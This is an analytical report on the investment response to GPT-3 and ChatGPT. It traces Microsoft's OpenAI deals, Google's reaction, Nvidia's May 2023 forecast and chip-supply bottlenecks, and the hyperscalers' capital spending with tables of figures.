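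Much of this preparation would probably have happened without AlphaGo. Google was already using its first TPUs in 2015, and it later ran AlphaGo on them in the match against Lee Sedol. The researchers who left to found language-model companies owed at least as much to Google's separate work on language as to AlphaGo. Companies were already competing for researchers by 2014, and OpenAI existed by 2015. The wider success of deep learning since 2012, which also led to AlphaGo, produced some of the talent and hardware behind the later boom.

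In June 2019, a month before the OpenAI investment, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that he had been dismissive while the leading AI laboratories were competing over game-playing systems. He began to take them seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built to make language models that Microsoft couldn't easily match, and he worried that his company was several years behind. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

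Scott's account supports the view that game-playing systems alone did little to change Microsoft's budget. It also suggests that the work behind them remained useful because the laboratories could reuse their infrastructure for something Microsoft wanted. Microsoft's $1 billion is better evidence of a response to language models than to AlphaGo. The clearest candidate for a direct corporate response to AlphaGo is DeepMind's own budget. The excess there was hundreds of millions of pounds over three years, while the four largest buyers of data-centre equipment were spending tens of billions of dollars a year.

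## Why did ChatGPT move budgets when GPT-3 had not?

Microsoft's first billion dollars, invested in OpenAI in 2019, helped produce the next breakthrough, GPT-3. Within six months of the deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained the model, according to the technology news site GeekWire. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2.

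ChatGPT was a smaller technical step than GPT-3 but far more important commercially. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a "research preview" of existing technology, according to court files that GeekWire examined.

| | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 28 May 2020 | 30 November 2022 |
| Main advance | Learning tasks from a few examples | Answering plain requests in conversation |
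| Access | Selected developers, from summer 2020 | Anyone who signed up, free |
| Users after two months | No public count | About 100 million |
| Revenue in the first two months | None | None |
| Early press coverage | Little | Worldwide |
| Hyperscalers' total capex over the next four quarters | Rose, largely because of pandemic demand | Roughly flat |

Companies shifted spending within their budgets in 2023, which is not visible in the last row. They were buying more AI chips, as Nvidia's forecast that May showed, while cutting other spending. Nothing similar happened after GPT-3.

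The figure of 100 million users doesn't measure daily use. In late January 2023, Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, which was all that OpenAI's computers could handle. Both numbers can be right, because the 100 million includes people who tried ChatGPT only once.

### What GPT-3 did change

Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. GeekWire found that Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but that neither company disclosed this until January 2023. Anyone measuring the response to GPT-3 in 2021 would therefore have missed the largest known investment. Some of that money may not have been a response to GPT-3, since the 2019 agreement had already given Microsoft an option to invest a second $1 billion.

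GPT-3 also helped its creators raise money elsewhere. Several of them left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. Most of the second round came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary technology investors thought of language models.

Other laboratories took about a year to announce models of GPT-3's size or larger.

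| Organisation | Model | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (China) | PanGu-α | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion |
| DeepMind | Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| Google | PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion |

Wu Dao's parameter count isn't comparable with the others, because the model used only some of them for each piece of text. Announcements can come long after training, so the table may make DeepMind and Google look slower than they were.

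These projects were real responses, but they were cheap. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. A laboratory could build a model several times as expensive with little effect on its parent company's finances. Microsoft's $2 billion and Anthropic's two rounds together come to $2.7 billion, less than 2% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2022 alone.

Total capex shows no response either. At its 2015–2020 growth rate, it would have reached about $163 billion in 2022, slightly more than the companies actually spent. An extra billion dollars for AI would not be noticeable in a total that size, but an increase on the scale of the later boom would be.

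### A public result that people read differently

Companies ignored GPT-3 even though information about it was public. OpenAI published a detailed paper, and Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, explained in 2020 why the model might matter. His essay defended the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks become more intelligent mainly by becoming larger and training on more data with more computing power. GPT-3 supported this because its gains had continued roughly as expected from smaller models, with no sign of levelling off. Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters were already affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million each.

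He then asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment" and invest aggressively. In his view, Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and staff to do so but lacked the conviction. He thought DeepMind expected to need many separate algorithms, each modelled on a brain function, and that Google's other main AI group preferred work it could soon put into products. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he could find no rival model of its kind with even a tenth of its parameters.

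Gwern guessed what these laboratories believed from their public work and researchers' comments online. He also strongly supported the hypothesis, so he had reason to see doubt as a failure of vision. But his essay is good evidence that an outsider in 2020 could see the case for a large investment from public information alone.

Many readers of the same paper drew a different conclusion. Two years later Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled "no fanfare and much scoffing" at the cost of training such a large model for moderate gains on standard tests. Some doubters were well informed. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would remain weaker at abstract reasoning than at other skills, and might at most become components of a more general AI. It also predicted that people would "make wonderful new things" with them.

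That last prediction matters for investment because a company that expected customers had reason to spend money on language models, even if it didn't believe the models would lead to human-level AI. In 2020, there was little public evidence of such customers.

### The first ten weeks after ChatGPT

Google reacted within three weeks. On 21 December 2022, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) relayed a New York Times report that the company's leadership had declared a "code red". Employees had raised ChatGPT at a company-wide meeting the week before. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved several teams onto new AI products ahead of a conference expected in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry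 Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*).

Pichai later said that he hadn't used the phrase, though he didn't deny that someone in management had, according to Fortune (2023). The Decoder, citing the New York Times and Bloomberg, wrote that Google planned more than 20 AI products for 2023 and that managers wanted generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in every service with over a billion users within months.

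Microsoft's reaction involved more money. On 10 January, Mathews and Kahn (2023) reported, citing sources, that it was weighing an investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI. Two weeks later Microsoft (2023) confirmed a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" without giving a sum, and Bass (2023) reported it as $10 billion.

| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2022 | Press reports Google's "code red" | 21 |
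| 10 January 2023 | Press reports Microsoft's investment plan | 41 |
| 16 January | Microsoft opens OpenAI's models to its cloud customers generally | 47 |
| 23 January | Microsoft announces the investment | 54 |
| 1 February | OpenAI starts a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription | 63 |
| 6 February | Google announces its chatbot, Bard | 68 |
| 7 February | Microsoft announces a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology | 69 |

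Most of these steps needed little new money at first. Google could reassign engineers without hiring any, and Microsoft already had OpenAI's models on its cloud. Microsoft had given a limited number of customers access in late 2021, according to *Microsoft leveraged its cloud business to access OpenAI’s tech* (Carpenter, 2023). The exception is the $10 billion, which equaled about 35% of Microsoft's 2022 capex but was committed over several years. ChatGPT may not have caused that investment.

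### Had Microsoft already decided?

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. Nadella wrote in an internal email that he worried Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, referring to the PC partnership from which Microsoft had gained far more than IBM. Negotiations over the investment began that summer. GeekWire reported the email in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyer presented it at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

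Other evidence from the case supports the early date. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in her notes that the company's most often mentioned goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI to reach this target before they made their next investment of up to $10 billion. The $10 billion figure therefore seems to have been under discussion well before ChatGPT had any users.

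Microsoft's investment came 54 days after ChatGPT's release, but the company was already preparing it about 23 months after GPT-3's release. The 23-month figure is probably a better measure of how long Microsoft took to recognise the technology's value. Even that may be too short, because Microsoft had started investing in OpenAI before GPT-3 existed.

ChatGPT could still have made the investment more likely, quicker or easier to defend. Microsoft had attached a revenue condition, and the public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI met it. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion Microsoft had by then committed to OpenAI. Comparing that forecast with one from summer 2022 would show how much ChatGPT changed Microsoft's expectations. The terms under discussion that summer would also help, because if Microsoft was already offering $10 billion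 unconditionally, ChatGPT didn't increase the amount.

The surviving record can't settle this. Many of the documents are exhibits that Musk's side chose to support his case, and they leave out much of Microsoft's own planning. They are strong evidence that talks came before ChatGPT, but they provide little evidence of what would have happened without it.

The investment total also understates what Microsoft gave OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't afford two supercomputers, one for each company, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. (A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by that June, according to GeekWire.)

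### Was it the model or the chat window?

By the time ChatGPT appeared, developers had been using closely related models for months. OpenAI dropped its API waiting list in November 2021 and released the first of what it later called its GPT-3.5 models in March 2022. An executive at Google or Amazon could have tested one for a few cents. If the models' ability had been enough to change budgets, spending should have started to shift by the summer of 2022.

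Instruction tuning, as an explanation, has the same problem, because OpenAI had made instruction-tuned models standard for developers in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests and good answers, often with people ranking the model's attempts. The original GPT-3 mostly continued whatever text it received, so a user who asked it to explain gravity to a child might get a list of other things to explain to children. Instruction tuning made the model much more likely to answer.

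The free chat window fits the timing better, since interest took off the day it launched. Users no longer had to enter payment details or know how to prompt a model that only continued text. They could also correct the model and ask follow-up questions, which made its abilities easier to discover.

The chat window wasn't enough by itself, though. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with as many parameters as GPT-3, on a free website. It drew a far smaller audience than ChatGPT did. Meta limited it to the United States and promoted it as research, so the comparison is imperfect, but the most obvious difference was that ChatGPT gave more useful answers. A good model that people could reach only through a developer's account had also failed. ChatGPT combined a good enough model with ease of use, so instruction tuning was probably necessary even though it wasn't the trigger.

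### Visible demand

ChatGPT's chat interface affected budgets because it produced demand that everyone could see. Before ChatGPT, only OpenAI and Microsoft knew how much people were using OpenAI's models. After its release, competitors could read that it had gained a million users within days.

Demand also created an immediate need for computers. In January 2023, Altman told Nadella that OpenAI was "so out of capacity" that users were having a bad experience, and later told him that it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. GPT-3 had shown that a larger model might be worth training, but now OpenAI needed more machines to serve people who were already waiting.

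ChatGPT's users weren't yet paying when Microsoft announced its investment, nine days before OpenAI began selling subscriptions, so ChatGPT's revenue can't explain the first response. Investors and managers were reacting to ChatGPT's use and assuming that revenue would follow.

Google's experience also suggests that budgets moved because of demand rather than surprise at the technology. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but hadn't given the public general access to it, so its leaders already knew that a computer could hold a fluent conversation. In December 2022 they learned that millions of people wanted to use one despite its mistakes, and that a competitor was willing to offer it.

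Dated internal messages could test this further. If Google's managers changed their plans within two or three days of ChatGPT's release, trying it themselves may have been enough. If they waited for user numbers or for signs that people were searching less, demand was more important. The public dates are too far apart to distinguish these possibilities.

### Google's search revenue and the rivalry with Microsoft

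Google had a particular reason to worry because ChatGPT could answer some questions without showing a page of links and advertisements. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue. One Google executive told the New York Times that the response to such systems was make or break for the company. GPT-3 had posed no comparable threat while only developers could use it.

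In April 2023, Fortune described reports that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk. The reports support the idea that fear of losing search revenue kept Google's response going, but they can't explain how the response began, because they came almost four months after the code red.

The threat to search explains Google's urgency better than it explains the wider rise in AI spending. Microsoft had a small share of the search market and stood to gain from disruption. Amazon and Meta had no large web-search business to protect, but they later raised their AI spending too.

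Rivalry could have spread the response from one company to the next. Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's Bing event, probably to get ahead of it. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) dates the Bing event to 7 February. But Google declared its code red 20 days before the first report of Microsoft's $10 billion plan, so Microsoft's moves in 2023 may have hurried Google's response but didn't start it. Google already knew that Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, though, so its managers may have expected something like the new Bing.

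Rivalry had also moved money long before ChatGPT. Confino (2024) traces Microsoft's AI investment to Kevin Scott's 2019 email about falling behind. In a memo that month asking the board for the first $1 billion, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. A competitor's unreleased or little-used technology was enough to worry one well-informed executive. It took a popular product to worry most of the industry at once. (The pressure later reversed: in December 2025 Altman declared a code red at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini models, as Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reported.)

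### The pandemic and interest rates

Interest rates were close to zero when GPT-3 came out, and the Federal Reserve had raised them to about 4% by the time of ChatGPT, so cheap money can't explain why ChatGPT drew the larger response. Technology companies were also cutting costs by then. Microsoft announced 10,000 job losses five days before its investment in OpenAI, and Alphabet announced 12,000 two days after Microsoft's cuts. These conditions should have made the response to ChatGPT smaller, but they may also have helped AI teams win money from other departments, since managers were already reviewing what to stop.

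The pandemic is a more plausible reason for the weak response to GPT-3, but probably not the main one. Few executives in May 2020 had time to study a language model they couldn't easily try, but if distraction had been the main obstacle, spending should have picked up once the emergency eased. By the summer of 2022 many offices had reopened and any developer could pay to use GPT-3.5, yet the hyperscalers' total capex for that year was still slightly below its old trend.

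## What did Nvidia's May 2023 forecast show?

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run large AI models, provided the clearest early evidence of the size of companies' AI hardware orders after ChatGPT's release. On 24 May 2023, 175 days after the release, Nvidia (2023) reported revenue of $7.19 billion for the quarter just ended and forecast about $11 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the next one.

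Analysts had expected about $7.2 billion for the next quarter, according to Fortune (2023), so the forecast was 53% above the consensus. Even the bottom of Nvidia's range was 50% above it. Blue Mountain Eagle's *Nvidia, On Its Way to $1 Trillion Market Value* (2023) calculated that the forecast implied earnings of about $2.04 a share, which was about 91% above the $1.07 that analysts had expected. For the quarter just ended, Nvidia had beaten the revenue consensus by only about 10%, according to Neagle (2023).

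Nvidia's shares closed 24% higher the next day. *Nvidia close to becoming first trillion-dollar chip firm after stellar forecast* (Soni, 2023) reported that this added about $184 billion to the company's market value, bringing it to nearly $939 billion. Some news stories give larger gains because they were published before trading ended. Bloomberg's *Nvidia (NVDA) on Track for Record $219 Billion Surge in Market Value* (2023) reported that the gain had reached $199 billion at one point in the day.

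The forecast turned out to be too low. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was $13.5 billion, 23% more than the company had forecast and 88% more than analysts had expected in May. Data-centre revenue rose from $4.3 billion to $10.3 billion and accounted for nearly all the growth. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* attributes the demand mainly to large language models and generative AI, with cloud providers and large consumer internet companies buying the most. Nvidia then forecast $16 billion for the following quarter, and its results came in at $18.1 billion. (Growth has continued since: Nvidia (2026) reported $96.2 billion for the quarter ending in July 2026.)

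### What analysts had missed

The consensus forecast of $7.2 billion implied no growth from the quarter that had just ended. Analysts who followed Nvidia daily had therefore missed the size of its orders almost six months after ChatGPT's release, even though the chatbot's 100 million users and Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI had been publicly reported. They weren't necessarily wrong for all six months, since many of the orders may have arrived only in the spring.

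Nvidia's published sales gave little warning of the May forecast. Its data-centre revenue was $3.6 billion in the quarter ending in January 2023, slightly below its level nine months earlier. The rest of the chip industry was in a slump (Smith, 2023, *NVIDIA Reports Q1 FY2024 Earnings*), and Nvidia's sales of gaming chips were down 38% from a year earlier.

The accounts of Nvidia's main manufacturer, TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), were even less encouraging. *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held five weeks before Nvidia's forecast, reported that TSMC's dollar revenue had fallen 16% in a quarter because of weak demand. It fell another 6% between April and June, according to *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), while Nvidia's sales almost doubled. AI chips were too small a part of TSMC's business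 to offset falling orders for other chips, so its total revenue fell even as demand for AI chips rose.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue also gives a rough estimate of how quickly AI hardware sales responded to ChatGPT. Revenue was $3.8 billion in the quarter ending in July 2022. Growth of 50% would have brought it to $5.7 billion a year later, but the actual figure was 81% higher. That was the first quarter clearly above the trend. It began five months after ChatGPT's release and ended eight months after it, which is a short lag for equipment that takes months to make.

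### From an order to revenue

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers goods, which can be months after a cloud company orders them. The cloud company orders chips or complete systems, often through a server manufacturer. If Nvidia can't fill every order, it decides how much of its supply each buyer gets, and when. TSMC makes the logic chips, which do the calculations, and joins them to stacks of fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia and its partners then build the packaged chips into systems.

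Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic chips roughly 16 weeks before Nvidia ships the finished product and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. The hypothetical order below uses those intervals and assumes that the customer pays 48 days after delivery, about how long Nvidia was waiting for payment that summer.

| Stage | Date in 2023 | First public figure that reflects it |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company orders accelerators | 1 March | Usually none |
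| TSMC makes the logic chips | 20 March | Nvidia's total supply commitments, 24 May |
| TSMC packages them with memory | 15 May | Nvidia's total supply commitments, 24 May |
| Nvidia delivers them and records revenue | 10 July | Nvidia's forecast, 24 May |
| The customer pays | 27 August | The customer's quarterly capex, late October |

Nvidia's forecast reflects this order five months before the customer's capex does. Nvidia could forecast sales that early because most of the goods were already in production. Based on Epoch AI's intervals, by 24 May TSMC had packaged the chips that Nvidia would deliver up to 19 July, so only the chips for the last 11 days of the quarter had yet to be packaged.

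The same intervals help separate ChatGPT's effect on production from that of GPT-4, which came out on 14 March. By then, TSMC would already have made the logic chips for deliveries up to 4 July. So Nvidia and TSMC were probably increasing production because of ChatGPT or earlier plans, although GPT-4 may have affected which customers bought the chips and how many more they ordered. Epoch AI's intervals describe production in 2025, so the 2023 dates could be off by several weeks.

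Nvidia's sales also show the shift towards AI in 2023, which the hyperscalers' flat capex totals did not show. Its data-centre revenue rose by $6 billion in one quarter, about 15% of the four hyperscalers' combined average quarterly capex in 2022. Even if they had bought all the extra chips, they could have offset the cost by cutting other spending.

Nvidia's revenue is an imperfect measure of the response, though. It can understate demand during a shortage, because it counts only what Nvidia could deliver. It can also overstate the growth in computing power. Between the two quarters, revenue rose 88% but the cost of goods sold rose only 59%, because Nvidia's margin grew. The company attributes this to a larger share of sales coming from data-centre products, which are more profitable than its other chips.

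### Why Nvidia couldn't sell more

Advanced packaging was the main limit on Nvidia's supply in 2023. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic chip and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose dense wiring lets data move between them quickly. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections for a modern AI accelerator.

In July 2023 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company could make enough logic chips for AI but that CoWoS capacity was very tight. He promised to roughly double that capacity and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024, according to remarks published by Counterpoint Research. TSMC also planned a packaging plant costing nearly NT$90 billion ($2.87 billion), according to Li (2023).

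TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, was less optimistic in September and expected the shortage to last another year and a half. He said that demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled, TrendForce reported, and that TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*. If the 80% is right, customers would have received about 25% more without the shortage. The true gap could have been smaller, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order more than they need. It could also have been larger if the wait discouraged some buyers from ordering.

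TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI has collected estimates from industry analysts. The growth rates below use the middle of each range.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |

TSMC more than kept its promise to double capacity, but the shortage outlasted Wei's forecast. By July 2024 the company predicted that supply would match demand by 2025, according to Chen and Shen's *Key TSMC earnings takeaways*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was still the main bottleneck in early 2025, so Liu's estimate was about right. TSMC had expanded capacity almost fivefold in two years, but orders had grown too.

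As packaging became easier to get, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main limit. HBM stacks memory chips on top of each other and can supply an accelerator with data much faster than ordinary memory can. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. Micron estimated that the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though some of that 94% increase may reflect higher prices.

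Demand for HBM grew quickly partly because each new accelerator needed more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200, so a memory maker would have to roughly double its output to supply as many B300s as it had H200s. Epoch AI describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out and expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

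Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025, and that logic chips were less of a constraint. It estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Makers of phones and computers bought most of the advanced logic, so AI companies could get more by outbidding them. They couldn't do this for packaging or memory because they were already buying almost all of it.

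The statements from TSMC and the memory makers' sold-out order books are stronger evidence of a shortage than the 90% figure. Manufacturers make HBM almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would buy most of it even if it were plentiful. Epoch AI's shares are also approximate, because it had to infer the number of chips from companies' revenue and assumed prices.

Buyers responded to the shortages by committing money further ahead. At the end of April 2023, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $7.27 billion for inventory and capacity, according to its *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*. Three months later the figure was $11.15 billion, up 53%. Nvidia said it expected its supply to rise every quarter through its next fiscal year, which ended in January 2025, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*.

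### Which other shares rose

Nvidia's forecast also led investors to bid up other companies' shares. AMD, its closest rival in AI chips, rose 11% the next day. TSMC gained 3.5%, SK Hynix 5%, and ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, 4.8%. The software companies C3.ai and Palantir each rose about 8% in after-hours trading, according to TechCentral (2023), although the forecast contained no direct news about their sales.

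Many technology shares had been rising for months. UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market* reports gains of 150% for Nvidia and 142% for Meta since ChatGPT's release. Even Alphabet's shares rose, although many investors had at first expected generative AI to hurt the company. These gains can't all be attributed to AI, since Meta, for example, was recovering from a long slump.

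A better way to isolate the effect of ChatGPT is to compare companies that could use generative AI with companies that couldn't. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of each company's work the technology could affect, based on its employees' jobs. Programmers, for example, were much more exposed than health-care workers. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a test portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and bet against the least exposed fifth earned 5%.

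A later version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), puts the return at 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% over ten trading days. The effect was stronger for companies that held more data. It was also separate from any gain to companies whose products used generative AI, so investors seem to have expected companies to save on labor or make their workers more productive.

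Two weeks is a short period, and companies with many programmers differ from companies with few in other ways, such as their sensitivity to interest rates. The result is still good evidence that some investors reacted quickly to ChatGPT. However, it concerns who might gain from using AI and is of little use for judging who would sell the hardware.

### Were investors slow, or were the orders secret?

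According to the efficient-market hypothesis, share prices already reflect all public information. If so, Nvidia's shares jumped 24% because the forecast contained information that investors couldn't have had before. The jump would then show that Nvidia's orders had been secret, and wouldn't be evidence that investors had been slow to understand ChatGPT.

Investors probably lacked the information to predict Nvidia's forecast, rather than having it and failing to use it. They knew that ChatGPT was popular and that it needed accelerators. But to forecast revenue, they also needed to know how many chips customers had ordered, how many TSMC could package, and how soon Nvidia could deliver them. Nvidia didn't publish those figures. It had them and still forecast $2.5 billion less revenue than it earned, although companies often forecast cautiously.

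The evidence favours secret orders as the main explanation for the size of the surprise. The forecast surprised even the most optimistic analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia ignites AI-related stock rally after 'blow-out' forecast* (2023). Analysts gain a reputation by being right when others are wrong, so if public information had been enough to predict the forecast, at least a few should have come close. Investors also bought the shares within hours of the forecast. If they were already revaluing companies by their workers' exposure to AI in December 2022, they are unlikely to have ignored equally clear evidence about Nvidia for six months.

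Investors already expected Nvidia to benefit from AI, and its shares had risen 109% in 2023 before the forecast. The forecast nearly doubled expected earnings for the next quarter, but the share price rose by only about 25%. Either shareholders had already allowed for much of the growth, or they doubted it would last.

Analysts may still have been slow to update their forecasts. Their consensus of flat sales fits poorly with a share price that had more than doubled in five months. Their individual estimates from February to May would help explain this mismatch. If a few analysts had found evidence in April of large orders at Taiwanese server makers and raised their forecasts, while the rest did not, slow updating would explain part of the surprise.

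## How long did ChatGPT and GPT-4 take to raise corporate budgets?

Nvidia's customers were buying far more AI chips by the summer of 2023, but most of the largest weren't spending more overall. The combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell by 3% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, then rose by 62% in 2024. Microsoft raised its budget within months, but Alphabet kept its budget almost flat for a year, and Meta and Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), cut theirs.

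The figures below come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023) and its 2024 and 2025 editions, which include finance leases. The 2022 AWS figure is calculated from the 10% fall in 2023.

| | 2022 ($ billion) | 2023 ($ billion) | 2024 ($ billion) | Change in 2023 | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 28.4 | 41.2 | 75.6 | +45% | +83% |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | +2% | +63% |
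| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | −12% | +40% |
| Amazon | 67.5 | 53.7 | 83.9 | −20% | +56% |
| of which AWS | 27.6 | 24.8 | 53.3 | −10% | +114% |
| Four companies | 159.4 | 155.3 | 251.2 | −3% | +62% |

The definition of capex matters most at Amazon. The company spent $67.5 billion in 2022 with leases and $63.6 billion in cash, but its finance chief told investors $59 billion, according to S&P Global (2023). The $53.7 billion for 2023 is a 20% cut from the 2022 total with leases, but would look like a 9% cut if compared with his figure. Epoch AI notes that Meta's numbers also differ slightly from the others because they include repayments on finance leases instead of new leases.

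### The lag at each company

Spending can be compared with two trends, both starting from 2022. The first grows about 25% a year, as the combined capex of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft did from 2015 to 2022. The second grows 10% a year, as capex would have if companies had kept investing a constant share of their revenue. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) reports that revenue at 20 large cloud and internet companies grew by an average of 10% a year over four years. Spending counts here as clearly above a trend if it exceeds it by at least 10%.

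| | 2023 spending against 25% trend | 2024 spending against 25% trend | First clear year (25% trend) | First clear year (10% trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +16% | +70% | 2023 | 2023 |
| AWS | −28% | +24% | 2024 | 2024 |
| Alphabet | −18% | +7% | 2025 | 2024 |
| Meta | −30% | −22% | 2025 | 2025 |

The order in which the companies raised spending is much more certain than the exact lags. Alphabet's lag depends on which trend is used. Meta's looks long partly because its capex jumped 67% in 2022, which raised the trend's starting point. But even if the trend started from 2021, Meta's 2024 spending would be only 5% above it, so the first year clearly above the trend would still be 2025.

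The combined total took longest to rise above its earlier trend. If the four companies had kept increasing their 2022 total of $159 billion by 31% a year, their average before ChatGPT, they would have spent about $274 billion in 2024, 9% more than they did. They passed that trend only in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. The delay was mainly due to Amazon cutting back on warehouses.

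Quarterly figures give a more precise date for Microsoft's budget increase. The first-quarter figures below were published in April (Platformonomics, 2023) and the third-quarter figures in October (Platformonomics, 2023). Changes are compared with a year earlier.

| 2023 | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $7.8 billion (+24%) | $6.2 billion (−36%) | $14.3 billion (−6%) |
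| July–September | $11.2 billion (+70%) | $8.1 billion (+11%) | $12.8 billion (−19%) |

Microsoft's capex growth was about on trend in the first quarter of 2023 and far above it in the third, so its response was clear no later than July to September, seven to ten months after ChatGPT's release. Alphabet spent more than a third of its 2023 capex, at least $10.8 billion, in the fourth quarter. That was roughly what a 25% growth trend would have given, so after three weak quarters Alphabet was back on its old trend but not yet above it.

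### Why Microsoft moved first

Microsoft ran ChatGPT on its own cloud, so it learned about the demand before its competitors and had to supply the machines. Platformonomics infers from later figures that the company probably sped up its spending in late 2022. On 25 April 2023, Microsoft (2023) told investors to expect a "material sequential increase" in capex because of AI infrastructure. Capex rose from $7.8 billion to $10.7 billion in the next quarter. In July, Microsoft (2023) said capex would rise every quarter until June 2024.

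AI was still bringing in little money. Microsoft expected AI services to contribute only about one percentage point of its cloud's 26–27% growth that spring, and two points in the summer. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said the company had to see demand and then spend the capital before it could earn the revenue.

Capex also understates Microsoft's AI spending. The company spent billions renting AI chips from smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, and it recorded the rent as an operating cost.

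### Why the others waited

Alphabet chose to keep its capex flat in 2023. In February, two months after the reported code red, it was still forecasting flat capex for the year. Platformonomics concluded that there had been "no infrastructure 'Code Red'" in 2023. One possible reason is that Google had spare machines. It had told investors that it was getting more use out of its existing machines, and it had extended their assumed life to six years. If Google moved existing capacity to AI, its capex would not include that part of its response.

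By early 2024 Alphabet's explanation for its capital spending had changed. Ruth Porat, its finance chief, attributed the jump in the last quarter of 2023 to the company's outlook for AI and said capital spending would be "notably larger" in 2024, according to S&P Global.

Amazon's capex reached $73.7 billion in 2021, when the company was doubling its warehouse network, and most of its later cuts were to warehouses and delivery. In 2023, capex fell by about $11 billion outside AWS and by less than $3 billion at AWS.

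Warehouses don't explain the AWS cut. AWS had been investing about 35% of its revenue, but revenue growth had slowed to 12–13%, so it probably had more ordinary servers than it needed. It also received fewer of Nvidia's H100 chips than its share of the cloud market would suggest. Platformonomics attributes this to Amazon's resistance to hosting a cloud service that Nvidia wanted to run on its rivals' sites, and says Amazon had to give in to get more chips. If this outsider's reading of public events is right, part of the lag at AWS came from its dispute with Nvidia.

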